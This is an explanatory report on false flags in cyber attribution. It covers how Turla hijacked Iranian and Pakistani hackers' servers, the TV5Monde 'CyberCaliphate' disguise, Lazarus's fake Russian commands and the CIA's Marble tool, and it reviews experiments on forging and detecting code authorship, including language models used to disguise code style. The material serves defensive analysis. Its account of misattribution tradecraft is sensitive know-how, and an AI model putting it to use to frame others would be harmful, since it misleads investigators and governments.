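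Symantec counted an installer for Neuron among Turla's malware. Four months later, the NCSC and NSA announced that Neuron was very likely Iranian. The packer is therefore weaker evidence than Symantec believed, although Turla could have wrapped a stolen tool in its own packer. The conclusion still holds because the other evidence does not depend on Neuron's origin, and because the agencies separately reported that Turla had logged in to Poison Frog panels.

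The NCSC had made the same mistake as Symantec. In advisories of 23 November 2017 and 18 January 2018, it had presented Neuron and Nautilus as Turla's tools because it had found them next to Snake on several victims' computers. Turla was using them, but so were the Iranians who had written them. Investigators realised this only after finding the tools on many more networks, some of which had no trace of Snake.

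Two pieces of malware on one computer may belong to different groups, especially if the computer is valuable. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu recall a machine in the Middle East that contained malware from six espionage groups, including Turla. Anyone who found Neuron before October 2019 and relied on the British advisories had reason to blame Russia, even if Iranians had installed it. The one public misattribution in this affair therefore attributed Iranian malware to Turla, the opposite of what a Turla false flag would aim for.

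### Was it a false flag?

Whether the takeover was a false flag depends on what Turla wanted. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told reporters that Turla had got into the Iranian systems to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them", which would make it a false flag. But the advisory the NCSC published the same day describes a group using Iranian tools and access to meet its own intelligence needs. Recorded Future judged that Turla's use of APT34's infrastructure was mainly opportunistic, and that misleading investigators was probably an added benefit.

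Turla's behaviour fits Recorded Future's view better. On the network Symantec studied, Turla used an Iranian server for one computer and its own tools for two others on the same day. It also communicated with some of the machines through its own servers. A group determined to frame Iran would not have left so much of its own malware nearby or tested Neuron on computers that already contained Snake.

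Symantec considered two other motives. Turla may have needed a way into the network and found that APT34 already had one. The timeline only partly supports this, because a Turla tool was on the first computer a day before the download from the Iranian server. But Symantec did not see how Turla first got in, so Turla may have used Iranian access earlier. Alternatively, Turla may have come across APT34 while preparing its attack and decided to cause some confusion. Leaked documents showed that the Poison Frog panel was easy to break into, so the diversion would have taken little effort.

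Recorded Future describes an earlier case, from 2012, in which Turla downloaded malware called Quarian onto a victim's computer and then uninstalled it. Researchers attribute Quarian to Chinese hackers, and Kaspersky took the episode as an attempt to mislead investigators. Deception is the obvious explanation, because malware that is removed straight away collects no information. The Iranian tools, by contrast, gave Turla access to networks and delivered its malware, so Turla would have had good reason to use them even if nobody had ever blamed Iran.

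British officials said they knew of no public incident that anyone had wrongly blamed on Iran because of the operation. This is weak evidence that no such mistake occurred, because organisations seldom announce that spies have been in their networks, and a victim who privately blamed Iran would have had no reason to look further. Still, from what is known, Turla hijacked the infrastructure to spy, and the disguise was useful but probably not the purpose.

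### Why borrowed servers mislead more than forged traces

A hijacked server contains no contradiction like the one that exposed Olympic Destroyer. An investigator who compared the Poison Frog panel and backdoor with APT34's earlier operations would have found a perfect match, and a more careful comparison would only have made them more confident in wrongly attributing the operation to APT34.

Combining several kinds of evidence does not help either, because the framed group really wrote the code, set up the server and chose the victim. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu warned in 2017 that an agency with this kind of access could leave traces that point to the wrong culprit and have "no discernible difference in quality" from real ones.

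Investigators can detect a hijacker from extra evidence, such as a connection from its own server to the hijacked one or a second set of malware on the victim's machine. A victim of the Poison Frog downloads could have found Turla's malware, but only a hosting company, a large network operator or a spy agency could have seen Turla's connection to the panel.

The confusion can also continue after the operation ends. Recorded Future warned that any TwoFace shell running in late January 2020 might be under Turla's control. After the takeover, finding a shell on a server showed that APT34 had probably been there, but not who was currently using it.

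Hijacking has drawbacks for the attacker too. Microsoft notes that the hijacker is limited to victims another group chose, who may not have the information it wants. If the hijacked group is careless, it can also trigger security alerts that expose both groups. The limited choice of victims is a severe problem for a state that wants to frame a particular country for a destructive attack, because that country's hackers must already be inside the right network. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu call misattribution through fourth-party collection an extreme outlier and advise against treating every campaign as a possible false flag.

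### Pakistani spies, criminals and a fellow Russian group

Turla kept using other hackers' access after the Iranian operation became public. In December 2024, Microsoft reported that Turla had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in the previous seven years, and judged that the purpose was always espionage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists the earlier cases, and ESET's 2025 findings add another group.

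| Date | Whose access Turla used | How Turla got it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | APT34, Iran | Broke in |
| 2022 | Andromeda, an old criminal malware network | Registered web addresses that its owners had let expire |
| 2022 | Tomiris, a group based in Kazakhstan | Unclear |
| 2022–2024 | Storm-0156, a Pakistani espionage group | Broke in |
| January 2024 | Storm-1837, a Russia-based group that targets Ukrainian drone pilots | Unclear |
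| March–April 2024 | Amadey, a criminal malware network | Bought or stole it |
| 2025 | Gamaredon, an FSB group | Gamaredon probably provided it |

The Pakistani case resembles the Iranian one, but investigators published much more of the evidence. Lumen carries a large share of internet traffic and can see which servers communicate with each other. While watching the Pakistani group Storm-0156, Lumen's researchers noticed that 11 of the group's command-and-control servers were exchanging data with three unfamiliar servers, rented from a company it had not used before. Microsoft confirmed that the three belonged to Turla. Lumen eventually counted 33 hijacked servers.

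Turla then moved from the servers to the Pakistani hackers' own computers. On 4 May 2023, someone using a Pakistani internet address operated a server that ran one of Storm-0156's usual tools for more than four hours. For over two hours that morning, the same address was also connected to a Turla server. Lumen concluded that Turla's malware was running on the hacker's workstation. From there, Turla could have taken passwords, tools and documents from earlier operations.

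Turla treated the Pakistani hackers' two main targets differently. In Afghanistan, it used the hackers' backdoors to install its own malware in the foreign ministry, the intelligence directorate and several consulates. With Indian victims, it mostly took documents the hackers had already stolen and stored on their servers. Microsoft saw Turla install its malware on just one Indian computer, and Lumen saw no such case. Microsoft suggests that Moscow may have had political reasons to be careful with India, that different FSB offices may cover the two countries, or that Microsoft may not have seen all of Turla's activity on the Indian networks.

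Turla launched its malware through the same legitimate Windows program that Storm-0156 used and gave the malicious file a nearly identical name. Microsoft says Turla may also have been trying to pass as the Pakistani group. Lumen goes further and argues that taking over other hackers' servers is Turla's distinctive way of shifting blame, while other Russian groups hide behind criminals' networks or commercial tools. But the access was again valuable in itself, so the dispute over the Iranian case applies here too.

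It is less clear whether Turla stole the access it used in Ukraine. Microsoft found that Turla had used computers infected with the Amadey malware to reach Ukrainian military devices, and had singled out those connected through Starlink, which front-line units often use. Criminals rent out Amadey, so Turla may have been a customer. Turla had probably also used a backdoor belonging to Storm-1837, but Microsoft could not determine how Turla gained control of it.

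ESET faced the same problem with Gamaredon, a group that Ukraine's security service attributes to Center 18 of the FSB. Gamaredon has infected hundreds or even thousands of computers in Ukraine, but in 18 months ESET had detected Turla on only seven there. In February 2025, a Gamaredon tool restarted Turla's backdoor, Kazuar, on one of these machines. In April and June, Gamaredon's tools installed Kazuar on others.

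ESET considers it very likely that Gamaredon gave Turla access and unlikely that Turla stole it. It cannot rule out theft, because the Gamaredon tool fetched its commands from a public web page and contained the token needed to edit that page. Anyone with the token could have written the commands, although Turla would then have had to reproduce Gamaredon's whole chain of tools. ESET's judgement relies largely on the fact that both groups belong to the FSB and that their KGB predecessors often worked together. In the Iranian case, the scanning was technical evidence against cooperation. In Ukraine, the technical traces would look much the same whether Gamaredon had shared its access or lost it, so analysts rely more on what they know about the two organisations.

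The Turla campaigns that researchers described in 2026 relied on the group's own malware. SC Media's *Turla group deploys new STOCKSTAY backdoor against Ukraine and Italy* (2026) reports that Google attributed the new backdoor to Turla in June. STOCKSTAY shares a good deal of code with Kazuar, and Turla has sometimes used the two together. Linking STOCKSTAY to Turla through the shared code assumes that nobody else has Kazuar's source code, much as the NCSC's early advisories assumed that only Turla had Neuron. In July, several countries publicly accused Russia of spying through Turla, according to Sîrbu's *Ce este Turla, instrumentul folosit de Rusia* (2026).

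In November, ESET described Cereal, a Turla toolkit it had found on government email servers in Kazakhstan and Romania. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers compromised government email servers to steal NATO, EU correspondence*, reports that Cereal hides inside the email server's normal processes and avoids outside infrastructure that defenders could discover and block. This left investigators few servers to trace, so Turla had less need to disguise itself with another group's servers.

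## Other known false flags and what the record leaves out

Most other known false flags were simpler than the forged header in Olympic Destroyer or Turla's use of Iranian servers. The attackers usually invented a group that claimed to belong to a real movement, or left foreign words in their code. One such disguise still misled the French government for about two months.

### The "CyberCaliphate" attack on TV5Monde

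On the evening of 8 April 2015, hackers took 11 channels of the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and put propaganda for Islamic State (IS) on its website and social media accounts. They also posted what they said were the identity cards and CVs of French soldiers' relatives. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate, a name that had appeared a few months earlier when hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Newsweek and US Central Command. France was fighting IS as part of an international coalition, and gunmen had attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris three months before.

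*French network's broadcasts hacked by group claiming IS ties* (Hinnant and Ganley, 2015) reports that anti-terrorism prosecutors opened an investigation the day after the attack. Interior minister Bernard Cazeneuve advised caution until investigators had hard evidence, but said that many elements pointed to terrorism. Culture minister Fleur Pellerin called it "an obvious terrorist act", according to the French news site Mediapart. The editor of another French site said the attack could be linked to two IS militants, one in Algeria who had built the malware and one in Iraq who had helped. His account looked like independent confirmation at the time, but it was wrong if the later attribution to Russia is right.

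*Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (Suiche, 2017) summarises a 2017 conference talk in which investigators from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, described the intrusion. The hackers first got in on 23 January 2015. On 11 February they created an administrator account, which investigators later noticed because its name was in English and the rest of the directory was in French. They then spent more than five weeks searching the company's internal wiki for passwords and checking that they still worked. On the night of the attack, they changed the settings of the broadcasting equipment so that it would fail when technicians restarted it. Just under two hours later, they erased the software on the network's switches and routers.

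The hackers had also put njRAT, a remote-control program, on one machine but never run it. ANSSI regarded it as a decoy but was not sure why they had left it. Hackers in the Middle East often used njRAT, so it would have suited the disguise.

On 9 June, a judicial source told reporters that the investigation was now focusing on Russian hackers, according to AFP's *France TV cyberattack probe focused on 'Russian hackers'* (2015). DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015) names the group as APT28, another label for the GRU's Fancy Bear. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade list as clues that the CyberCaliphate had no history before its first attacks, that the website where it published TV5Monde's data was in a block of internet addresses APT28 had used before, and that the registration details of the CyberCaliphate's own domain led to other APT28 domains. They thought the CyberCaliphate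 could have remained a useful front if the hackers hadn't made a couple of small errors.

These clues connect APT28 to the CyberCaliphate's website, so they are stronger evidence than the APT28 malware found at the station. Russian spies and jihadist hackers could have broken into the station's network separately, which would also explain the malware.

Britain publicly blamed Russian military intelligence (the GRU) for the TV5 Monde attack in October 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. The deception misled investigators for two months, but France did not formally accuse the GRU until 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack, when the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) listed the sabotage among the GRU's operations.

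Nobody has established the motive. Secureworks' *IRON TWILIGHT Supports 'Active Measures'* suggests that the GRU wanted to make the French more afraid of terrorism, or was testing its ability to carry out such an attack, including the false flag.

### Russian words in North Korean malware

Lazarus, the North Korean group that the GRU later imitated in the Olympic attack, had tried to pass as Russian. In February 2017, a Polish security site reported that hackers had broken into several banks by planting malicious code on the website of Poland's financial regulator. The malware included a backdoor whose commands were Russian words written in Latin letters.

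Kálnai and Poslušný (2018), in *Lazarus Group*, explain why analysts didn't believe that a Russian speaker had written the backdoor's commands. Malware authors usually identify commands by numbers or short English words, because these are quick to type, but this backdoor used the 12-letter Russian word "ustanavlyvat" for "install". Analysts at the British company BAE Systems found basic errors in the Russian and concluded that it was "most likely the result of an online translation", according to iTnews' *Malware authors camouflage code with Russian terms*. The command to start a session, for example, was "nachalo", a noun meaning "beginning", where a Russian speaker would have used a verb.

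This disguise seems to have fooled no one who commented publicly. BAE Systems and Symantec had linked the malware to Lazarus almost immediately because it shared encrypted text and clean-up scripts with the group's older tools. BAE Systems explained the Russian words on 20 February, less than three weeks after the first news of the attack. Kaspersky later reported that someone had connected to one of the group's servers in Europe from a North Korean internet address. The operator had made many other connections through other countries, so this single short one was probably a mistake.

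The disguise was part of a wider change. Group-IB's *Lazarus arisen* reports that after the Bangladesh bank theft of February 2016, the group modified its tactics and tools, adapting to new circumstances and misleading researchers.

Some foreign words are harder to interpret. Recorded Future's *North Korea Targeted South Korean Cryptocurrency Users and Exchange* describes malware from late 2017, also linked to Lazarus, that had function names in transliterated Chinese. The words for "decode" and "key" made sense where they appeared, but a third, "yinzi", did not. The attackers may have been trying to frame China, but they may also have bought the code from a Chinese supplier or had a programmer who spoke some Chinese.

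### Cases since 2022

On the night of 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers replaced the front pages of about 70 Ukrainian government websites with a threat in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. The message referred to old Polish grievances against Ukrainian nationalists, and the image's location data pointed to Warsaw. Polish speakers quickly noticed that the Polish text was a bad translation. A senior Ukrainian security official at first suspected a group tied to Belarusian intelligence, but within three days the Ukrainian government had publicly blamed Russia. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice charged five officers of the GRU's Unit 29155 and a civilian over the wider campaign, which included a wiper disguised as ransomware.

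In July 2022, a group called HomeLand Justice claimed a destructive attack on the Albanian government. It posed as Albanians angry that their country sheltered an Iranian opposition movement. The pretence lasted less than eight weeks. Albania investigated with help from Microsoft and the FBI, concluded that Iran was responsible, and broke off diplomatic relations on 7 September. HomeLand Justice was a front persona, since it blamed no existing organisation.

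Analysts can also see a false flag where there is none. In early 2023, a group called Anonymous Sudan began overwhelming Swedish and other websites with traffic, and the Swedish security company Truesec concluded that the group was probably a Russian operation posing as Sudanese activists. In October 2024, the US Department of Justice charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group and did not allege that Russia was behind them.

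### Published types and counts

Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's 2016 paper is still a useful starting point for counting false flags because it compares seven hacking groups. It sorts the cases by what the attackers manipulated or exploited: language, the choice of victims, the public's familiarity with hacktivists, or another state's reputation. Some of the seven groups did not try to frame a specific party.

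| Group | Misleading evidence | Did it point to a specific real party? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Atlas | Arabic, Hindi and English text; hijacked South Korean routers; unrelated Chinese-style malware sent to researchers | No, the clues contradicted each other |
| Wild Neutron | Romanian and Russian words; victims with no common thread | No |
| Lazarus | Invented hacktivist groups, such as the "Guardians of Peace" in the Sony attack | No |
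| Sofacy (APT28) | The CyberCaliphate and two other supposed activist groups | Yes, Islamic State |
| Duqu 2.0 | The nickname of a Chinese officer indicted in the United States | Yes, APT1 |
| TigerMilk | A stolen certificate already known from Stuxnet | Yes, Stuxnet's authors |
| Turla | Chinese malware left for investigators to find in 2012 | Yes, Chinese hackers |

By the definition used here, four of the seven groups carried out false flags, though the evidence differs a good deal between them. In the TigerMilk campaign against Peruvian institutions, the hackers signed their malware with a certificate that had expired years earlier, in 2010. Such certificates identify a program's origin and can help malware get past security checks, but this one had expired and had no use except as a false flag, which makes the case convincing. The case also shows that analysts can recognise planted evidence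 without learning who planted it, since nobody has publicly identified the hackers or explained how they got the certificate.

The case against Sofacy is harder to check because Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade say they are withholding some of the evidence to protect sensitive data and sources. They also concede that they have no solid proof for one of the three fronts, the Yemen Cyber Army, and that Iran may have been responsible. Wild Neutron may not have planted anything, since hackers for hire could leave words in several languages and have unrelated victims.

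*Cyber Attribution 2.0* (Pahi and Skopik, 2019) divides false flags more simply, into those made of technical traces and those that work through public events and opinion. Lazarus's Russian commands are the technical kind. The TV5Monde attack was mostly the second kind, because its disguise depended on propaganda and the fear that followed the Charlie Hebdo killings. Neither typology includes an estimate of how common false flags are. Two researchers at one company chose the seven groups as examples to make a point, so the proportion of four out of seven can't be applied to cyberattacks in general.

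### The CIA's Marble software

The CIA has also faced accusations of framing others, because of a program called Marble. WikiLeaks published its source code on 31 March 2017 as part of Vault 7, a large leak of the agency's hacking tools. Marble scrambled the readable text in malware so that analysts and antivirus software could not use it to recognise the CIA's work. The code also contained examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. WikiLeaks argued that the CIA could use these languages to make its malware look foreign, and could even pretend to hide the foreign words to make them more convincing. Many security researchers thought the examples were there to test whether the scrambler could handle other alphabets. Their explanation fits a tool built to hide text, and WikiLeaks pointed to no operation in which the CIA had used Marble to frame anyone. The Cipher Brief similarly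 explains the CIA's use of other hackers' tools as a way to save time. Chinese agencies nevertheless treat Marble as proof of framing. In October 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center cited it in a report arguing that Washington had made up the Chinese link to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government and Microsoft attribute to China. Even if Marble could plant foreign text, that would not show that anyone did so in the Volt Typhoon intrusions, where the hackers mostly used tools already present on their victims' computers.

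### Why exposed cases cannot give a success rate

A false flag enters the public record as a false flag only after someone exposes it. If it works, the attack is recorded under the framed party's name. Suppose researchers have exposed 20 false flags. If they catch four out of five, attackers have tried 25 times and succeeded five times. If they catch one in twenty, attackers have tried 400 times and succeeded 380 times. The 20 known cases fit either history, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers try false flags or how often they succeed.

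One reading of the exposed cases is that deception usually fails. The GRU and Lazarus had state resources and still made elementary mistakes. A forger has to make every trace agree, because a single contradiction may be enough for an investigator, who can come back years later with new data. A large destructive attack also attracts many investigators, who compete to find each other's errors.

The record may instead show only the failed forgeries. Bad Russian and bad Polish are easy to spot, so a list of exposed cases would be full of crude forgeries even if most forgeries were good. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's remark about the CyberCaliphate's small errors supports this reading, and so does the difficulty of telling a hijacked server from one its owner is using. Some cases also stay private. Kaspersky reported TigerMilk and much of its work on Wild Neutron only to paying customers, and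 spy agencies may never reveal what they have found.

Each reading probably holds for different attacks. A forger who sabotages a prominent target in a country with capable intelligence services, or with allies that have them, faces years of scrutiny from people with access to secret evidence, so lasting success seems hard. When a spy leaves a few false clues in the network of a small ministry, the only investigator may be one overworked contractor, or there may be none. Most of the known cases are little help in understanding this second situation, because somebody had chosen to investigate them closely.

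Exposure also doesn't necessarily mean that a false flag failed, because some need to work only for a short time. In 2012, investigators spent many hours on Turla's Chinese decoy, which gave Turla time to remove its own malware and leave before researchers exposed the trick.

Other false flags may be aimed at the public rather than investigators. The Cipher Brief argues that if people lose confidence in attribution, the political will to respond weakens. Pahi and Skopik also see public opinion as a target. An attacker with this aim could succeed even if every intelligence service knew who was responsible. In an interview republished by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Maurer says a state might use an attack to send a signal, knowing that the recipient can identify the sender but most others cannot.

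### Has a government retaliated against the wrong state?

No publicly known false flag has led a government to retaliate against the wrong state. After the TV5Monde attack, French ministers blamed Islamic State, which France was already fighting, and France is not known to have taken any military action in response to the hack. It extended its air strikes from Iraq to Syria in September 2015, but by then French investigators had been looking at Russian hackers for more than three months.

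The closest candidate is an American drone strike that killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined IS in Syria, in August 2015. Press reports had linked him to the CyberCaliphate's takeover of the Central Command accounts, which Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade treat as part of the Russian deception. But the Pentagon justified the strike by saying that Hussain had published the personal details of American military staff and encouraged attacks on them, so it had reasons to kill him regardless of who had taken over the accounts.

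Honest mistakes have also nearly caused a crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, American officials suspected Iraq of a series of intrusions into Pentagon computers. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had been coaching them. The timing had been enough to raise suspicion of Iraq without any planted evidence.

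The absence of a known case in which a government punished the wrong state is only weak reassurance, because an undiscovered error would now count as a correct attribution. Outsiders would have trouble finding such an error, since governments often keep their best evidence secret.

Governments have also usually responded slowly. Albania took almost eight weeks to cut diplomatic ties with Iran, and the United States took 32 months to bring charges over the Olympic attack. Investigators needed two months to recognize the CyberCaliphate as a false flag, so a French government that retaliated within days would have acted before the deception was discovered.

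## Experiments on forging and detecting an attacker's traces

Investigators of real attacks can seldom confirm who was responsible, so the known cases cannot show how often investigators are wrong. In an experiment, the researchers usually know from the start who wrote the code or launched the attack. Most experiments test a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new ones to a programmer, team or hacking group.

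### A hacking contest with known attackers

Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, used traffic that the organisers recorded during the 2013 contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Twenty teams each defended a small network of vulnerable machines while trying to break into the others' networks. The researchers extracted about 10 million attacks from the recordings and labelled each with its sender, target, time, service under attack and a fingerprint of the payload (the data sent to break in). They also counted the bytes and processor instructions in each payload.

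The researchers trained the classifiers to identify which team had sent an attack. For each target, they used the first 90 per cent of the attacks for training and the rest for testing. Random guessing among the 19 possible attackers would be right 5.3 per cent of the time. The best method, which combines the votes of many decision trees, averaged 37 per cent accuracy, and the other three were between 26 and 31 per cent.

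The researchers counted an attack as deceptive when several teams had used the same payload against the same target. By this definition, just under 35 per cent of the distinct attacks were deceptive. Teams sent the shared payloads repeatedly, and these repeats made up almost 90 per cent of all attacks. The definition covers much more than false flags. A team that copies a rival's successful payload may only want the points, just as hackers from two countries may both use Mimikatz because it works.

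Repeats of shared payloads also caused most of the errors, which is the study's main finding about deception. But if these repeats made up nearly 90 per cent of the attacks, they would have caused most of the errors even if they were no harder to attribute than the rest. The researchers do not report accuracy for the remaining attacks alone, so the study doesn't show how much deception lowered accuracy.

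To correct for copying, they tried keeping only the three most frequent users of each payload in the training data, and average accuracy rose to 42 per cent. When they instead kept only the team that had used the payload first, it fell to 34 per cent. A tool's first user was therefore a poor guide to who would use it next, which was also the problem with Neuron, the Iranian backdoor that Turla stole. Results also varied widely by target. Keeping the top three users raised accuracy from 41 to 68 per cent for attacks on one team but cut it from 48 to 16 per cent for attacks on another.

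### Recognising programmers and imitating them

Classifiers can learn to recognise programmers by their habits, such as how they name variables or which kind of loop they prefer. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, tested how easily a forger could exploit this. They used programs by 204 entrants in Google Code Jam, a contest in which everybody solves the same problems, so that differences between programs reflected style and not subject. Two leading classifiers identified the right programmer 88 and 90 per cent of the time.

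The researchers then built software that rewrote a program step by step, without changing what it did, until the classifier gave a wrong answer. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. Most of the rewrites changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines.

Hiding is easier than framing somebody because any of the 203 other names will do, whereas framing requires a particular one. A later study, *RoPGen* (2022), also treats them as separate attacks, which it calls "hiding" and "imitation". Quiring's team tested imitation on 20 of the programmers, making each one pose as each of the others. The success of the imitation depended on what the forger had available.

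| Who judged the code | What the forger had | Hid the real author | Passed as the chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | The classifier's scores | 99% | 69–71% |
| Trained classifiers | The scores and two samples of the target's code | Samples not needed | 77–81% |
| Trained classifier | Two samples and a home-made substitute for the classifier | Not tested | 52% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Disguises designed to mislead older classifiers | 44–88% | 3–26% |

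The third row is closest to a real false flag, since hackers can't submit drafts to the investigators for scoring. But they can read published analyses to learn what investigators look for, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer probably did. Even without the scores, the forger succeeded about half the time.

People did little better than the classifiers at spotting the changes. Fifteen students and professionals each judged six programs, knowing that three had been altered, and were right 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. However, they were computer scientists, not malware analysts, and could examine only the code.

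The last row of the table comes from *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI language models could tell if the same person had written two pieces of code. In 100 pairs, both pieces were by the same author, but one was disguised. In another 100, one author had imitated the other's style. The models failed to recognize the shared author in 44 to 88 of the disguised pairs, depending on the model and the wording of the question, but mistook only 3 to 26 of the imitations for the imitated author's work.

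This offers limited reassurance to anyone at risk of being framed, because the models mostly answered "different". With the simplest question, Gemini answered "same" for only 21 of the 200 pairs in one test. A model that seldom links two programs will rarely implicate an innocent person, but it will also miss most disguises. With a more detailed question, GPT-4o answered "same" more often, recognising 56 of 100 disguised authors but also accepting 25 of 100 imitations as genuine. Warning the models that the code might be disguised raised GPT-4o's best overall accuracy from 65.5 to 70 per cent.

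Hiding a writer's identity also appears easier than imitating another writer, which matters for emails and for the statements of invented hacktivist groups. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models hid an author's identity in up to 92 per cent of attempts and impersonated another author in up to 78 per cent. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which used samples from more than 400 real people, language models came close to their styles in formal writing such as news and email but did worse with casual writing such as blogs and forum posts. A forger would thus find it easier to fake a group's official statement than its members' chat. Language models also translate fluently, so investigators will probably find fewer mistakes like the clumsy Russian in Lazarus's malware.

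These results apply only loosely to malware, because investigators usually have the compiled program, which has lost its comments and layout, and several people may have written it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) summarises earlier research that found some programming habits survive compilation.

Short pieces of code are also hard to attribute. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven language models on 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. The models made most of their errors where different people had solved a problem in the same standard way, and pieces of fewer than 200 tokens (words and symbols) contained too little style to identify anyone. A routine shared by two pieces of malware may be that short.

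In tests by Dipongkor and colleagues, disguised code misled an older classifier 42 per cent of the time and misled six of the seven newer models less often. The models that relied on many features resisted the disguises best, because each disguise changed only some of those features.

### Code written by language models

A hacker can now ask a language model to rewrite a program in a different style. Pordanesh and Tan tried this on ten samples of Java code, using a classifier that recognised which software project a sample came from. GPT-3.5 hid the origin in 24 per cent of attempts and GPT-4 in 29 per cent. Of 80 rewritten programs that the researchers tested, 46 still compiled and passed their tests, and only eight of those also escaped recognition.

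Ten samples are very few, and both models are long out of date. Most failures were programs that would not compile, a mistake newer models make much less often, so the success rate today is probably much higher. The study recorded only whether the classifier could no longer link the code to its original project, and did not measure whether a model could make code pass as the work of a chosen person.

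Language models may be making coding style weaker evidence of who wrote a program, even when nobody is trying to hide. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 22,074 public software projects linked to scientific papers in *code_transformed*. Language models tend to join the words of a name with underscores, as in "max_length". In the projects' Python code, the share of function names in this form rose from 40.7 per cent in early 2023 to 49.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the style trends in the study began before language models were common, so the models cannot be the only cause. But if programmers accept more suggestions from the same few models, their code will become harder to tell apart.

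Language models have recognisable coding styles. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), the best classifier identified the model behind a C program 97.6 per cent of the time. Removing the comments lowered the accuracy of four of the other classifiers by only about two to three percentage points, so most of the evidence was in the code itself. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90 per cent accuracy in choosing among 20 models. Accuracy remained between 85 and 93 per cent after automatic tools had compressed the code, renamed its identifiers, or scrambled and partly restored it.

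Both studies used ordinary programs, and *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* lists malware and the hackers behind it among the subjects for future research. The paper also warns that models may grow more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart.

Even a perfect method would identify only the model that wrote the code. Many people use the same model, so the result would be more like learning which compiler built a program than who wrote it. Hackers could also exploit the method to frame China by writing their malware with a Chinese model that anyone can download, because the code would contain real traces of that model. If an accused government claimed that its AI had gone rogue, the test would at most confirm that its AI was involved, which the government had already admitted.

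### Automated attribution of malware

Security companies receive far more malware than their analysts can study, so researchers have trained classifiers to assign it to known hacking groups. These classifiers work well on unaltered files. For *RoMA*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 6,360 samples from 18 groups, including Lazarus and APT28, and a standard classifier identified the right group 90 per cent of the time.

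The researchers then altered the files in places that do not affect how the program runs, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer had done with the Rich header. Accuracy fell below 2 per cent. When they trained a classifier on both original and altered files, its accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent under the same attack.

The simulated forger knew every detail of the classifier, an advantage a real forger would not have. But the attack counted as a success if the classifier named any wrong group, so the experiment measured only whether the forger could avoid being identified. The results in the table above suggest that framing a chosen group would have been harder.

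The labels are also less certain than those from the hacking contest. They came from public databases, and analysts at a Chinese security company checked them. If a false flag had deceived those analysts, the classifier's training data would have included their mistake.

A classifier can attribute malware to the wrong country even when nobody has planted false evidence. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, trained a classifier on malware from 12 groups, then repeated the training with one group left out each time. An ordinary classifier can only assign a sample to a group it was trained on. When the researchers left out Gorgon Group, which is probably based in Pakistan, the classifier assigned many of that group's 193 test samples to APT28 or APT29, two groups linked to Russia.

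Their remedy was a system that can decline to answer. In the hardest test, 87 per cent of the samples came from 60 groups that were not in the training data, and the system declined to answer for 94 per cent of those samples. It answered for 70 per cent of the samples from groups in the training data, and 95 per cent of those answers were right.

Together, these figures imply that only about 60 per cent of the system's attributions would be right. Out of 1,000 samples, 870 would come from unfamiliar groups, and the system would wrongly assign about 52 of them to a known group. The other 130 would come from known groups, and it would attribute about 91 of them, 86 correctly. That makes about 143 attributions, of which 86 would be correct. Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when most of the malware comes from groups the system has never seen. The researchers also did not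 test malware designed to resemble a known group's.

Besides malware, language models can read incident reports and compare descriptions of an attacker's methods. Their accuracy varies widely between tests. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o named the right attacker 40 per cent of the time, while two much smaller models trained for security work reached 80 and 84 per cent. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on a range of tasks, and the best, GPT-5, linked attacks to the right group 89 per cent of the time.

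Meng and colleagues scored one task, detecting false flags, with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a system finds most of the false flags and raises few false alarms. GPT-5 again did best, with 0.68, and a model specialised in cybersecurity did worst, with 0.29. Accuracy and F1 are different scales, so the two results can't be compared exactly, but GPT-5 was far from reliable at spotting deception.

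Evidence that attackers had deliberately reused was a minor cause of error in the study overall. It affected less than 3 per cent of cases for the general-purpose models, while conflicting reports affected about 25 per cent. This may only be because the test material, drawn from existing tests and published reports, contained few such deceptions.

### What laboratory data leave out

None of these studies ran the most direct test of a false flag, which would be to give experienced investigators a realistic intrusion with planted evidence and count how many blame the wrong party. The classifiers were usually given a single file or a burst of traffic, and often a fixed list of suspects, while real investigators can keep looking for new evidence and suspects for years.

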